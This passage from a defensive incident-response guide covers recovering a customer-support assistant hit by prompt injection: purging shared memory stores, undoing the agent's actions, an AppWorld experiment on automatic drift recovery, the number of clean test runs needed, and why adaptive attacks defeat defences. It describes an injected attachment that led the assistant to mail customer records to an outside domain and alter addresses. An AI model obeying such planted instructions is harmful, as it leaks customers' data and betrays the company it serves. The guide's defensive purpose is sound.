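The order of cleanup matters when agents share stores. If an engineer cleans the assistant's memory at 13:00 and the second agent synchronises its own copy at 13:05, the instruction returns. *Compositional Threat Analysis* illustrates this danger with invented infection rates for two groups of agents. Before responders remove it, an infected agent in the first group infects an average of 0.75 others there and 0.40 in the second group. An infected agent in the second group infects 0.45 there and 0.55 in the first. Neither group could sustain the infection alone, but together the number of infected agents grows by about 9% per generation. Responders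 should therefore disconnect the agents and clean all of them before reconnecting any. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) applies a similar order within one memory, withdrawing everything derived from a bad source before republishing what passes a check.

### Reversing what the agent did

Cleaning the stores does not undo actions the agent has taken outside the system. The effect of such an action is reversible if a further action can restore the earlier state, compensable if it cannot be undone but a payment, correction or apology can partly make up for it, and irreversible if neither is possible.

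| Effect of the injected instruction | Kind | What the responders can do |
|---|---|---|
| A job still waiting in the queue | Reversible | Copy it for the investigation and delete it |
| A delivery address changed by the second agent | Reversible, if a log holds the old value | Restore the old address |
| A parcel sent to the wrong address | Compensable | Send another and try to recover the first |
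| A customer told the wrong refund period | Compensable | Write to correct it, and perhaps honour it |
| A customer's record mailed to the unknown domain | Irreversible | Warn the customer and change any password in the record |

The same action can belong in different rows depending on the company's records. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines an operation as irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state using only the information it has at recovery time. By that definition, overwriting an address is irreversible if the old one wasn't logged, even if staff could phone the customer to ask for it.

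Rolling back the whole customer database to 09:00 would also erase the morning's legitimate changes, including those made by other departments. Responders should reverse the injected changes individually, starting with the latest. Before each reversal, they should check that the record still holds the value the agent wrote. If a customer corrected the address at 11:00, restoring the 10:00 value would introduce a new error. Staff or ordinary code should make these corrections, because the agent may still be following the injected instruction.

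### An experiment in automatic recovery

El Hamraoui and colleagues tested how much of this work a program could do. They studied behavioural drift, in which an agent departs from its task because of an injection or its own mistake, and distinguished three types. In the first, the agent only read things and the cause is gone, so returning to an earlier point in the conversation is enough. In the second, the agent only read things but the cause remains, such as a poisoned email that it will open again. In the third, the agent changed something outside itself.

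A separate detector identifies the step where the agent seems to have started drifting from the task. The recovery program works backwards from that step, using a small language model to judge whether each step served the task. If a step did not, the model lists any changes the agent made, looks up the documentation for them and judges which are reversible. After finding several steps in a row that served the task, the program either returns the conversation to a point before the drift or sends a report to a person.

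The researchers injected a different task into agents working on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They had trained IBM's Granite 3.3 to serve as the small recovery model.

| Cause of the drift | Agent | Completed without drift | With drift, no recovery | Recovery by Granite | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | GPT-4o | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
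| Still present | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Still present | GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

With GPT-4o, recovery restored most of the performance lost to the injection. With GPT-4o mini, it restored much less, because the agent often failed to use the warning about the remaining cause after the rollback. With only 40 tasks, a difference of five percentage points is two tasks, and GPT-4o's score without drift differed by about seven points between the two settings. The table is therefore good evidence that recovery can work, but it doesn't reliably show which recovery model is better.

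The experiment covered only the two types in which the agent changed nothing. If the program finds a change, even a reversible one, it passes the case to a person instead of reversing it. For session 272, in which the agent sent a message, the program would at best produce a useful report. The support desk can make the second type easier to handle by excluding the attachment from search, so that the rerun agent never retrieves it and does not depend on a warning.

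### How many clean runs are enough

To check that the attachment is gone, the responders repeat the searches from the 12 exposed sessions and look for its passages in the retrieval traces. To check whether the repaired assistant would resist the same text if it came back, the testers put the passage back into the prompt on an isolated copy and count the attempts to send mail. They repeat this test many times because the model followed the text in only some sessions.

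If the attack succeeds with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* independent clean runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials at rate *p* must be at most 5%, so *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Success rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
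| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Eleven clean runs are enough to show that the assistant no longer sends mail in a quarter of exposed sessions, as it did that morning. But all eleven could easily be clean even if the repair had only reduced the rate to 5%. If a run takes three minutes, 299 runs take about 15 hours one after another, or half an hour on 30 copies running in parallel.

With an upper limit of 1%, the number of leaks to expect depends on how many sessions load the instruction. The passage reached about 4.8 sessions an hour, so at 1% the company would expect one leak in roughly 21 hours. If the instruction were in a shared memory that all 160 hourly sessions loaded, the company would expect 1.6 leaks an hour, more than the original 1.2.

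The runs must also be independent. If the program reuses a saved answer, 59 runs give no more evidence than one. Settings that make the model's output nearly repeatable have a similar effect. Testers should use the live settings with saved answers switched off, and confirm the same day that the unrepaired version still fails. If a run fails, they should repair the assistant again and start a new count. Repeating an unchanged test until 59 clean runs appear does not give 95% confidence.

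The testers should also check the scoring. Saleh and colleagues found that a scoring program could record a failure even when the model had revealed the secret, because the answer was in an unexpected format. At the support desk, a script that counts only delivered messages would miss an attempt that the mail server blocked. The testers should count the model's attempts separately from the delivered messages.

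### Why a new wording defeats the test

The 299 clean runs apply only to one passage, one model and one set of settings. An attacker whose message fails can rewrite it, and those runs don't limit how often the new version could succeed. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for many of these defences. When the attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

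Testing many attack wordings helps less than it seems, because a test can only put an upper limit on the average success rate of the testers' wordings, and an attacker can choose the most successful one. Suppose one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do. A test of 59 randomly chosen wordings would have a 55% chance of missing the one that works, and an attacker who finds it can use it in every later attempt.

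Only checks outside the model, such as the mail server's limit on recipients, can give assurance that does not depend on wording. An engineer can test that limit by sending requests without the model, and a few attempts per route are enough, though the list of routes may be incomplete. Runs with the model are still worth doing because they show how often the checks will have to block a request.

### Returning the assistant's tools and credentials

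The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service in phases, each with criteria, approvals and closer monitoring. The support assistant has been running under a new identity with few permissions, and each phase adds one source or permission.

| Stage | What returns | Fact to check first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared memory, from the rebuilt copy | Every note traces to a session outside the exposed set, and searches for the instruction and the address find nothing |
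| 2 | Past ticket attachments in document search | Each passage matches the fingerprint of a file that staff have checked, and the 12 repeated searches return no copy of attachment 88 |
| 3 | Adding new attachments to the index | A harmless test file sent with a ticket stays out of search results until staff approve it |
| 4 | The job queue | Every job created since 09:00 has a recorded outcome, new jobs carry their session number, and the second agent's mail account refuses a test message to an outside address |
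| 5 | Mail to addresses not on the customer's record, with staff approval | A test message stays unsent while approval is pending, even when a lookup runs in the same step |

Channels that can send data out are restored last because their failures are the hardest to reverse. If a harmful passage survives stage 2, mail is still on hold.

Before each stage, the engineer tries the old credentials again. After it, the engineer checks the service's settings to confirm that the new identity gained only the intended permission. Adding one thing at a time also makes a fault easier to locate. A reasonable minimum wait between stages is two and a half hours, the same monitoring period as for a hosted agent. Waiting won't reveal an instruction that stays dormant until a particular message arrives, so the checks on memory and the index matter more than a wait without incident.

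The company should decide in advance what would make it reverse a stage of the restoration. A blocked message that the ticket does not explain, or a new note with no recorded source, is enough reason for the engineer on duty to withdraw the latest permission and reopen the investigation.

The assistant's old access to every customer's record should not return at any stage.
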